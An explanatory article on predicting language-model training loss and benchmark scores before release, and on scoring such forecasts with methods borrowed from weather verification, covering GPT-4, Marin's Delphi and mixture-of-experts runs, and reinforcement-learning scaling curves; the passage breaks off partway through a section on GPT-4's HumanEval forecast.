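# Predicting how frontier AI models will behave before training or release, and scoring the predictions

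## How a forecast is scored, and what weather services do with the scores

A language model is a computer program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. A developer makes a model in a training run, in which a computer works through an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. The loss is the average penalty for these predictions, and lower is better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). After the run, the developer tests the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring procedure, and may then deploy it (release it to users).

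Frontier models, the most capable of their day, cost a great deal to train, and a developer cannot easily undo harm that follows a release. Developers and outside forecasters therefore try to predict a model's final training loss, its benchmark scores, and how often it will misbehave in use. They need a procedure for telling good predictions from bad ones. Meteorologists have argued about how to score forecasts since the 1880s, and weather services now score theirs every day.

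### The loop, step by step

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, runs one of the leading global weather models and publishes the model's scores every year. Its six-day forecast is a convenient example.

The quantity being forecast has to be defined exactly. ECMWF scores, among other things, forecasts of the height at which air pressure has dropped to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5 km up, at the points of a standard grid over a named region. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) uses the grid and rules that the World Meteorological Organization recommends, so that centres can compare their results. ECMWF issues the forecast six days before the date it concerns.

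Instruments do not cover the whole atmosphere, so each centre compares its forecasts with its own "analysis", a best estimate of what happened that combines observations with a short-range forecast from the model. Some of the model's errors can carry over into that estimate. In the tropics, a centre can also lower its measured error by smoothing its analyses and forecasts. For short-range tropical winds at the 850-hectopascal level, ECMWF has the smallest overall error when forecasts are compared with direct observations, but not when each centre's forecasts are compared with its own analysis. Centres therefore also need to check forecasts against readings from balloons, ground stations and ocean buoys.

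The score in this example is the root mean square error: take the difference between forecast and analysis at every grid point, square it, average the squares, and take the square root. On its own the number means little, because some months are easier to forecast than others. ECMWF therefore computes the same error for a persistence forecast, which assumes that the atmosphere will stay as it is today. Another common baseline is climatology, the long-run average or frequency for the place and season. (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use a "no change" baseline of the persistence kind for OpenAI's models.)

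In the latest year that Haiden and colleagues cover, the error of the six-day forecast reached its lowest value in both hemispheres. In the southern hemisphere, the error of the persistence baseline had also fallen slightly, so quieter weather probably explains part of the improvement. In the northern hemisphere, the forecast improved even though the persistence error had risen.

Next, forecasters trace the error to its source. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes a forecast for 15 February 2014 that was badly wrong over Europe after six days. Most of the error came from a large atmospheric wave that was out of phase with the forecast. The wave traced back to the tropical East Pacific, a region with few wind observations, where the forecast had already gone wrong within 24 hours. An experiment tested this diagnosis by rerunning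 the forecast with only that region kept close to the analysis, and the error over Europe fell by about half.

The last step is to change the method. On 12 November 2024 ECMWF switched to a new version of its model, Cycle 49r1, which takes in more temperature readings from ground stations and represents uncertainty in the model's physics differently. The second change affects ECMWF's probabilities, which it estimates from the spread of an ensemble of about fifty forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. For temperature near the ground in the northern winter, the ensemble's error fell by 11% one day ahead and by 2% ten days ahead. Results in the tropics were more mixed. After the switch, ECMWF also noticed that the spread had grown too much, so that single ensemble members gave rather extreme scenarios. It lists excessive spread for surface winds among the known problems that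 the next version, Cycle 50r1, addresses. According to ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide*, that version has been in use since May 2026, about eighteen months after the previous upgrade.

Each year ECMWF also presents its scores to a technical committee from outside the forecasting team, and the committee publishes its own assessment (Haiden and Chevallier, *Forecast performance 2025*). In October 2025 the committee congratulated the centre on its lead in upper-air forecasts and noted that other centres do better on some surface variables, especially short-range precipitation.

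### What the scores show since 1981

Bauer and colleagues report that forecasts three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Their accuracy curves for the two hemispheres start in 1981 and converge after 1999, which they attribute to better use of satellite data. More recently, Haiden and colleagues report that the share of large errors in ECMWF's temperature forecasts fell from about 7% to 3% over the last 20 years. ECMWF counts a forecast as a large error when the penalty for its whole probability distribution exceeds 5 °C.

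Progress is uneven, which is easy to see because the annual report uses a consistent set of plots from year to year. The latest edition shows no clear improvement in one long-running measure, the number of days ahead that the 500-hectopascal forecast stays above a fixed level of accuracy.

The same scoring also works for a newer forecasting method. In 2025 ECMWF put into operation AIFS, a machine-learning system that learns from past analyses instead of solving the equations of physics, and it scores AIFS and the older model on the same quantities. Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS's medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15% smaller than the older model's for most variables. AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but its errors in their intensity are generally larger.

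It is hard to say how much of the long improvement in forecasts came from scoring. Satellites, supercomputers and better physics account for much of it, and no weather service had all of these but never checked its forecasts, so there is nothing to compare against. A more modest argument for scoring is that it shows researchers where forecasts fail and lets them test whether a proposed change helps. Bauer and colleagues call daily, global evaluation a fundamental advantage over many other sciences for this reason. The East Pacific experiment and the two model upgrades are examples.

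### Scores for probabilities

A forecast of "70% chance of rain" is neither right nor wrong when the day turns out dry. Judging such forecasts requires many of them and a score that compares each stated probability with what happened.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both scores. A language model's loss is a logarithmic score of its predictions of the next token.

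To turn either score into a measure of skill, compare it with the baseline's:

skill score = 1 − (forecast's score ÷ baseline's score)

A value of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative value means worse. Take five days in a place where it rains on 40% of days, with climatology as the baseline:

| Day | Stated chance of rain | Outcome | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
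|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 80% | rain | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Tuesday | 60% | dry | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Wednesday | 30% | rain | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Thursday | 10% | dry | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Friday | 10% | dry | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Forecaster's average | | | 0.182 | 0.511 |
| Baseline's average (40% every day) | | | 0.240 | 0.673 |

The skill score is 0.24 on both measures. If the forecaster had said 1% on Wednesday instead of 30%, the Brier skill score would have been −0.17 and the logarithmic one −0.77. If the forecaster had said 0%, the logarithmic penalty would have been infinite. The choice between the two measures therefore depends on how much it matters when a forecaster rules out something that then happens.

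Both are proper scoring rules: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the forecaster believes the probability is *q* and states *p*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term does not depend on *p*, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*, so forecasters expect the smallest penalty when they report the probability they believe. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% would expect the smallest penalty by saying 0%.

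For a quantity such as temperature, ECMWF uses the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to a whole probability distribution. To compute it, ECMWF squares the error in the forecast probability that the temperature will be below, say, 10 °C, does the same for every other threshold, and integrates over all thresholds. ECMWF also uses this score to count large temperature errors.

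Calibration is different from skill. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they say 70%, on 10% of the days for which they say 10%, and so on. Someone who says 40% every day in the town above is calibrated over the long run but has no skill against climatology. A second forecaster sorts the days into two equal groups, with rain on 70% of the days in one and 10% in the other, and forecasts those percentages. Their Brier score is 0.15 and their skill score is 0.38. A third forecaster sorts the days equally well but is overconfident, and says 90% instead of 70% for the wetter group. Their Brier score is worse, at 0.17, but with a skill score of 0.29 this miscalibrated forecaster is still much more useful than the first.

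Weather services check calibration separately. In a well-tuned ensemble, the spread of the members should match the typical error of their average. Haiden and colleagues point out that, besides matching on average over a season, the spread must be wider on the days and in the places where the forecast is actually less certain.

### Why a baseline: Finley's tornadoes

The standard warning against scoring without a baseline dates from 1884. J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued forecasts from March to May of that year for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, each saying whether conditions favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

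| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley published the percentages of his tornado forecasts that proved right, and over the whole period 96.6% were correct. Two months later, in the same journal, G. K. Gilbert pointed to a "serious fallacy". Tornadoes are so rare that someone who forecast "no tornado" all 2,803 times would have been right 98.2% of the time.

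Finley did much better than chance, with 28 hits from 100 tornado forecasts, where 100 forecasts placed at random would have had about two. Gilbert proposed a ratio that subtracts the hits expected by chance, and it gives Finley 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another measure that same year, the hit rate minus the rate of false alarms on tornado-free occasions, which gives 0.523. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian research centre, uses a third measure to calculate a 36% improvement over chance, and adds that 72% of the tornado warnings were false alarms. But if the forecasts are treated as probabilities of 0 and 1, Finley did worse than a baseline of always forecasting no tornado. He made 95 errors and the baseline made 51, which gives a Brier skill score of −0.86.

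The same table can make the forecasts look like a great success, a moderate success or a failure, depending on the score and the baseline. Percentage correct is the least defensible score because it treats a missed tornado and a false alarm alike and gives full credit for easy cases. The other scores measure different things, and a forecaster who can choose among them afterwards can nearly always find a flattering one, so forecasters should choose the score and the baseline when they make the forecast.

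Finley warned that reports from about 800 stations were too few to cover the districts. Some of his 72 false alarms may therefore have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

### How many forecasts a verdict needs

A lucky forecaster can look skilled for quite a while. Suppose someone predicts only whether a rate will rise or fall, and is right 60% of the time, when a coin flip would be right 50% of the time. How many forecasts does it take to distinguish the forecaster from the coin?

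The answer depends on the risks one accepts. A common choice is a 5% chance of crediting a pure guesser with skill (a one-sided 5% test) and a 20% chance of missing skill that is really there (80% power). NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the handbook of the US standards institute, gives the formula. With 1.645 and 0.842 as the values of the normal distribution for those two risks:

N ≥ [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 153

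A small-sample correction raises this to 163. The number of forecasts needed falls steeply as the forecaster's accuracy rises. Without the correction, the same formula gives more than 600 for a forecaster who is right 55% of the time and 37 for one who is right 70% of the time.

A test with 20 forecasts will usually miss modest skill. Someone guessing gets 14 or more right nearly 6% of the time, so a forecaster must get at least 15 right to pass at the 5% level. A forecaster whose true accuracy is 60% does that only about one time in eight, so failing the test is weak evidence of having no skill.

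The formula also assumes that forecasts are independent, but benchmark scores for a single model tend to move together, since a model that is better at one kind of problem is often better at others. If ten such forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as two independent ones. Weather is also correlated from one day to the next, but a weather service issues forecasts every day for the whole globe. A developer that releases four models a year and makes one independent directional forecast for each would need 38 years to collect 153. Scoring the size of the error as well as its direction can yield more information from each case, but it doesn't make related cases independent.

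### Three grades of evidence

It matters, finally, when the forecaster fixed the forecast, because someone who knows the answer can fit a method to it without meaning to.

A backtest tries a method on outcomes that people already knew when they built it. The first computer weather predictions, made at Princeton in 1950, were backtests, and the first real-time computer forecasts followed in Stockholm in 1954. Backtests take little effort and can cover many cases at once, and a method that fails one is hardly worth trying live. Success is less informative because the builder may have tried several formulas, dropped awkward cases or chosen the variables that happened to work, and the published error will not include the failed attempts.

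Preregistration prevents most of this. The forecaster records the forecast and the scoring rule, with a date, before anyone knows the outcome. Operational weather forecasts routinely meet that standard, because the service publishes them and scores them by rules it set beforehand.

An outcome-blinded forecast falls in between. The forecaster fixes it before seeing the outcome, though the outcome may already exist. Williams and colleagues use the term for forecasts they revised after a model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the data that would test them. Such a forecast cannot have been fitted directly to the result, but readers have to trust that nobody looked, and news about the released model may still have reached the forecasters.

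The grade concerns how far one can trust a measured error, and a preregistered forecast may still turn out badly. Weather services still use backtests. A winter forecast gets only one result a year, so ECMWF judges its seasonal system largely on reruns of the years 1993 to 2016. Live forecasts are a slower and stricter test. Haiden and Chevallier report that those for the winter of 2024–25 showed some skill over the northern hemisphere but missed the cold in North America.

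## The result of a training run predicted from smaller runs

The final training loss is probably the easiest property of a language model to predict. A developer trains a series of small models, fits a formula called a scaling law to how the loss falls as training compute rises, and extends it to a run hundreds or thousands of times larger. Developers need these forecasts because a very large run costs too much to tune by trial and error. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives this as the main reason for the company's work on predictable scaling.

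### Fitting the curve

The developer trains the small models by one recipe: the same architecture, the same mixture of data and the same rules for choosing the settings. Each model's final loss is one point on a graph. A computer then finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that bring this formula closest to the points:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

*L* is the final loss and *C* is the training compute. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The developer forecasts the final loss by putting the planned run's compute into the formula.

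The last term, *c*, is the irreducible loss, which would remain however much compute went into the run. Some loss remains because text is partly unpredictable. A sentence that begins "She ordered a", for example, could continue with "coffee" or "taxi". Researchers can't measure *c* directly, so they infer it from how the fitted curve bends, and the value they get also depends on the data and the recipe. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the power law as a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales, but when the formula includes *c*, only the loss minus *c* gives a straight line.

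As an example with invented values, suppose *c* is 1.70, *b* is −0.05, and the reducible part of the loss (everything above *c*) is 0.80 for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP. Then *a* is 8. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. At 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times more compute, the reducible part is 0.80 × 0.708 = 0.57, and the forecast loss is about 2.27. A model with that loss gives the actual next token a geometric average probability of about 10%.

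An error of 0.2% in this forecast is a difference of 0.0045 in loss. The curve is so flat at this point that lowering the loss by that much would take about 17% more compute, and lowering it by 1% would take more than twice the compute. A small percentage error in loss therefore corresponds to a much larger percentage difference in compute, partly because the error is divided by the total loss, three quarters of which is irreducible, meaning that no amount of training changes it.

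The formula works only within a limited range. As compute approaches zero, its predicted loss becomes infinite, whereas an untrained model that gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 128,256 has a loss of 11.8. The formula also cannot represent overfitting, in which a model that is too large for its data does worse on new text as it grows. Developers use it where fresh data are plentiful, and forecasting a run that repeats its data many times would need a different formula.

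### GPT-4

OpenAI used this method for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Its engineers trained smaller models the same way, each with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the formula above to the results. They forecast GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. They chose loss because it tends to be less noisy than other measures across different amounts of compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began and used no partial results from it.

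The report says the fit predicted the final loss "with high accuracy", but it gives no percentage. The evidence is a graph in which GPT-4's point lies on the dotted curve through the smaller models. The graph shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. OpenAI withheld the actual amount, along with the model's size and data, so outsiders can see that the forecast was close but cannot repeat the calculation.

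OpenAI's account puts the forecast before the outcome, so it wasn't a backtest. It falls short of a preregistration that others can check, because OpenAI published the forecast and the result together. (OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a test of programming, which belongs with the benchmark forecasts in the next section.)

### Why the settings must change with size

A scaling law predicts the result of a large run, assuming the large model is trained as well as the small ones. OpenAI makes the same assumption when it applies power laws to "properly-trained" models. Training the large model equally well is hard because settings that suit a small model can be wrong for a large one.

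The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's internal numbers. A rate that is too high can make the loss jump or the run fail, while one that is too low makes the model learn less than its compute would allow. A developer who tunes the small models carefully and then guesses the learning rate for the large one may get a loss well above the curve, even if the curve was right.

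Marin, an open project that began at Stanford in 2024, learned this on an earlier model. It publishes its code, data recipes and training logs, and its full-time engineers now work for the non-profit Open Athena. For the earlier model, which had 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), Marin largely scaled up the recipe of an 8-billion-parameter model. Marin reports in its retrospective that the old data mixture and training schedule mostly transferred, but the loss became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls that the team had more or less gambled on the settings. The fix included "QK norm", which limits the size of the quantities that the model's attention mechanism compares.

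Marin's later Delphi project replaced such guesses with rules. According to Marin's description of a Delphi model, the recipe turns a compute budget into a complete set of settings. One rule multiplies the learning rate by (*T*₀/*T*)^0.3, where *T* is the number of training tokens and *T*₀ is 2.5 billion. That factor is 0.74 for a run on 7 billion tokens and 0.19 for the largest Delphi run, on 628 billion. The published step counts imply that the amount of text per step also grows, from 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens in the smaller run to 2,048 sequences in the larger.

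The recipe also uses an optimiser (the procedure that updates the model's weights) that keeps the overall size of each main weight matrix at its starting value. Developers normally use a separate setting, weight decay, to stop these matrices from growing. Delphi doesn't need it, which leaves one fewer setting to get wrong at large scale.

A small run can also look healthy when a slightly higher learning rate would make it unstable. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a test at 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP that applied the size constraint to the embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers. At the normal learning rate for that table, the run looked healthy, and the largest spike in the gradient (the signal that directs each update) was about 6 times the median. With the rate 1.2 times higher, the largest spike was about 60 times the median, and with the rate 1.4 times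 higher, it was about 700 times. The team removed the constraint from the embedding.

### Delphi's forecast

Delphi is a set of models that Marin trained at compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. At each of several budgets, the team trained models of different sizes. A larger model uses more compute per token, so it trains on fewer tokens for the same budget. The best size is large enough to give the model the capacity it needs but small enough to let it train on enough text. The best results at successive budgets give the curve for the scaling law. Developers call this set of runs an IsoFLOP grid because the runs in each row use the same amount of compute.

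One of the published models has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained with 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It was trained on only about one token per parameter, so it was probably one of the oversized models in its row. The largest Delphi run had 25 billion parameters and used about 25 tokens per parameter, based on the figures in Marin's description of that model.

Marin preregistered a forecast for the loss of this largest run, at 10²³ FLOP. The fit used runs of at most about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/300 of that compute. The final loss came within 0.2% of the forecast. On the invented curve above, a 0.2% error in loss would correspond to a difference of about 17% in compute, which is small for a 300-fold extrapolation.

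Marin also left runs at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP out of the fit, and its release includes repeated runs with different random seeds. A seed determines the random choices in a run, such as the model's starting values. Two runs that differ only in their seeds end with slightly different losses. No scaling law can predict that difference, but the repeated runs can be used to measure its size.

Extrapolating by a factor of 300 works only if the small runs span a wide enough range of compute. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers test this for midtraining, a later phase in which a model continues training on a different mixture of data, by removing the largest small runs from the fit and seeing how the predictions for 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP change. The predictions get worse when the cutoff drops to 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the fit fails with a lower cutoff. These are backtests, but they show how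 much the forecast depends on the few largest small runs.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) collected data on 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. It concluded that the best error one can expect is about 4%, because results vary between random seeds, and that predictions with errors of up to 20% can still help a developer choose between designs. Delphi's error was one-twentieth of that 4%.

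The comparison somewhat favours Delphi, because Choshen and colleagues used models that others had trained for other purposes, while Marin built its small runs to make this forecast. Choshen and colleagues' figure also summarises many fits, whereas Delphi's headline figure comes from one large run. A fairer reading is that a developer who controls the whole series can predict results much more accurately than an outsider who fits curves to whatever models are public.

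### What a cheap forecast would have scored

A 0.2% error may be less impressive than it sounds, because loss changes slowly with compute and a crude forecast might also come close. The invented curve gives an idea of how close. Suppose a developer has three small runs, at 3 × 10¹⁸, 3 × 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, with losses of 2.653, 2.550 and 2.457. The large run, at 10²³ FLOP, then has a loss of 2.266, exactly on the curve.

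| Baseline forecast for the large run | Predicted loss | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Same loss as the largest small run | 2.457 | +8.4% |
| Straight line through the last two runs, against the logarithm of compute | 2.224 | −1.9% |
| Power law without *c*, through the smallest and largest of the three runs | 2.230 | −1.6% |

The "no change" forecast is easy to beat. A method with a 0.2% error has a skill score of 0.98 against it, and a method with a 1% error still scores 0.88. The power law without *c* is harder to beat. A method with a 0.2% error scores 0.87 against that baseline, but one with a 1% error scores only 0.37.

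The power law without *c* also shows why the irreducible term is hard to estimate. At the middle run, it differs from the true curve by only 0.15%, which variation between seeds could easily hide. At 10²³ FLOP, the difference is 1.6%. Two formulas could therefore fit a developer's small runs about equally well but give forecasts that differ by the equivalent of an almost fourfold change in compute.

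These scores come from made-up numbers, and real scores would depend on the shape of Delphi's curve. Still, a preregistration that included a simple baseline would let readers judge how much the scaling law contributed. The baseline would require no extra training runs, because it uses the same small ones.

### The mixture-of-experts runs

Marin next tried to forecast a different kind of model, called a mixture of experts. Its network contains many alternative blocks, the "experts", and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Marin's first large model of this kind had 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion were used for each token. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 10²³ FLOP, as much as the largest Delphi run.

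*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast loss as 2.252. Hall reports that the final loss was within 1% of the forecast, and according to the summary published with Liang's post, the run beat the forecast. Together, these reports put the final loss between 2.23 and 2.25. Marin keeps its public record of the run in issue 4697 of its GitHub repository.

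"Within 1%" is an upper limit, so the actual error may have been much smaller. If it was close to 1%, it was five times Delphi's error, and on the invented curve it was equivalent to more than doubling the compute. An error somewhat larger than Delphi's would not be surprising, since Marin had less experience with this architecture and its router is another part that can behave differently at scale.

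An obvious baseline for this run too was to assume that the new design does no better than a Delphi model with equal compute. Hall estimates that the new recipe could in theory match Delphi with 6.7 times less compute. On the invented curve, this advantage would lower the loss by about 2.3%, so a forecast within 1% would have beaten the baseline by a fair margin.

A second mixture-of-experts model, Snowball, had 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Dial reports that Snowball also came within 1% of its loss target. The two models' losses are not comparable, because Snowball's training data contained more code, which is easier to predict than ordinary prose. A forecast of loss therefore has to specify the text used to measure the loss.

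Including Delphi, three large Marin runs have ended close to their predicted losses. This is encouraging, but the same people made all three forecasts with closely related methods, and three results are too few to show whether a stated range of uncertainty would be calibrated.

### A forecast that is also a target

A loss forecast can change the training run it predicts, because engineers compare the loss with the forecast as the run proceeds. If the loss is too high, they look for a fault. They may repair the software, lower the learning rate, return to an earlier saved version of the model or start again. The forecast's final error then depends partly on the scaling law and partly on how well the engineers corrected problems during the run.

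Detecting faults during training is a good reason to forecast the loss. Without a forecast, a fault that raises the loss by 1% might go unnoticed, since nobody would know what the loss should have been. But intervening in a run because of the forecast makes the forecast's accuracy harder to interpret. If a team abandons a run that has fallen behind and restarts it, the published comparison may include only the successful attempt. A full record would include the failed attempts and every intervention.

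Predictability can influence which design a team chooses. Dial explains that Marin wanted to show with its next model that it could train large mixture-of-experts models "in a stable and predictable manner". The two earlier runs had reached their targets without sudden jumps in loss. That evidence would not have applied to a very different design, so such a design needed a larger advantage elsewhere to justify the risk. Marin's forecasts are therefore accurate partly because Marin chooses designs it expects to be able to forecast. A developer trying a radically new design should expect larger errors.

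The next model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 20 times as much as Snowball, the largest earlier run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a public forecast, based on runs 300 times smaller, of the model's score on Paloma, a standard test of how well a language model predicts text. Open Athena called the forecast "a lower bound on performance" because the team intended to improve the model during the run.

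Because the prediction is worded as a lower bound, it fails only if the model does worse than the bound, whereas a point forecast can also fail by being too low. If the model does much better, the bound holds even though the scaling law may have been quite inaccurate. A cautious team could also set the bound so low that the model would almost certainly exceed it.

Early in September 2026, Hall wrote that the run was lining up with the team's predictions. Pretraining finished on 5 November. Dial reports that by then the data mixture had changed twice, and the team had lengthened the passages the model processes at once from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. Some of these changes may have been part of the original plan, but the training losses before and after a change of data are measured on different kinds of text, so only the Paloma score can show whether the forecast was right.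 If that score is better than predicted, the team would need a second run without the improvements to separate their effect from the error of the scaling law, and nobody is likely to pay for one.

A forecast is still wrong when the model turns out better than predicted. The forecast loss for Marin's 129-billion-parameter model was 2.252, and a final loss of 2.230 would have missed it by 1%, the same as a final loss of 2.275. A team that investigates only losses above the forecast will come to prefer pessimistic forecasts, and its models will keep beating them without any improvement in its scaling law.

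### Reinforcement learning

Developers now improve their models partly through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and partly through the post-training that follows. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI recently published its internal measurements of pretraining loss. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress over most of that period came almost entirely from post-training, although he notes that changes in how models divide text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. If he is right, even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss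 would not have predicted most of the improvement.

Reinforcement learning needs a different curve. Its results usually come as the share of problems solved, which rises with training and cannot exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*M*/*C*)ᴮ)

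*R*₀ is the share solved at the start, and *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises. Separating *A* from *B* is useful because a recipe that improves quickly may level off early, while one that starts slowly may reach a higher ceiling.

In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to the end of the run, and the later results followed it closely. The test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems, so the result does not show that the curve can predict performance on other kinds of task.

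This forecast extrapolates by a factor of 2, compared with 300 for Delphi, and starts from the first half of the same run. A developer can use it to decide whether to continue, but only after half the compute has been used. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 used no results from GPT-4's own training.

The choice of curve also matters more here. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that the company's reinforcement-learning recipe sustains long "log-linear" improvement, in which each doubling of training adds about the same amount to the score. A sigmoid is almost log-linear in its middle section, so early results may fit both curves. For example, suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the halfway point after 10,000 GPU-hours, with *B* equal to 1. It solves 33% of problems after 5,000 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000 and 47% after 20,000, so it gains nearly 7 points with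 each doubling. At 100,000 GPU-hours, a log-linear forecast would be 62%, which is above the model's ceiling, while the sigmoid gives 56%.

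## Benchmark scores predicted from smaller runs of the same recipe

A developer who can forecast a model's loss to within 1% may still be unable to predict its benchmark scores well. Loss falls smoothly with compute, partly because it is an average over a very large number of token predictions. A benchmark score depends on complete answers, and an answer with one wrong step usually gets no credit.

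### How a smooth loss can hide a jump in the score

If a maths problem has 20 steps that must all be right, and a model has the same independent chance of success at each step, its chance of solving the problem is the per-step chance raised to the 20th power. The loss per step is the negative natural logarithm of the per-step chance.

| Chance of getting each step right | Loss per step | Chance of solving the problem |
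|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 82% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 lowers the loss per step by 0.13 and adds about one point to the score, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the loss by only 0.04 and adds 46 points. A forecaster who expects an accuracy of 0.95 will predict a score of 36%, but if the model reaches 0.96, it will score 44%.

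Prediction is hardest at the low end of the table. If a developer's three small models get 50%, 60% and 70% of steps right, all three will probably score zero on a test of 500 such problems, even though the models differ a good deal. The developer can't predict from three zeros when the score will start to rise. This arithmetic may explain some of the abilities researchers call "emergent", meaning that small models show no sign of them and larger ones do. Real models are messier than this example because steps vary in difficulty and a model can sometimes catch its own mistake.

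The loss that developers usually forecast also averages over all kinds of text, most of which has little to do with any one benchmark. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) hypothesizes that this averaging hides useful information about individual tokens, and that no simple family of formulas fits every benchmark.

### Multiple-choice questions

Performance on multiple-choice questions might seem easier to forecast, because the model only has to pick one option. In a common version of these tests, the tester computes the probability that the model gives to each option as a continuation of the question, and takes the most probable option as the model's answer, without having the model write anything.

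Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 4% and the three wrong ones 3%, 2% and 1%. The other 90% goes to text that isn't among the options. The model gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 6% and the wrong ones 7%, 1% and 1%. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, 2.8 instead of 3.2, as a scaling law would predict, but it gets the question wrong. To forecast that mistake, a developer would have to know how the probabilities of the wrong options change as models grow.

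Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for this effect in five model families and twelve benchmarks. ("Downstream" tasks are those people use a model for after pretraining.) For each question, they measured the correlation between its score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. The share fell to about 40% when they counted only the probability on the available options, and it fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy did not restore the correlation.

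These correlations are for single questions. A benchmark score averages results over hundreds or thousands of questions, so some of the shifts among wrong options will cancel out. The study explains how a score can become harder to predict than the loss, but it does not measure how far off a forecast of the whole benchmark score would be.

### GPT-4's programming score

OpenAI dealt with the problem of near-zero scores in 2023 by choosing a different quantity to forecast. HumanEval is a test in which a model writes short Python programs, and the pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate:

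−mean[log(pass rate)] = *αC*⁻ᵏ

*C* is training compute, and *α* and *k* are positive constants. In the 20-step example, the negative logarithm of the chance of solving the problem is 20 times the loss per step. If the loss per step changes smoothly, so does this quantity, even where the pass rate looks flat and then rises sharply.

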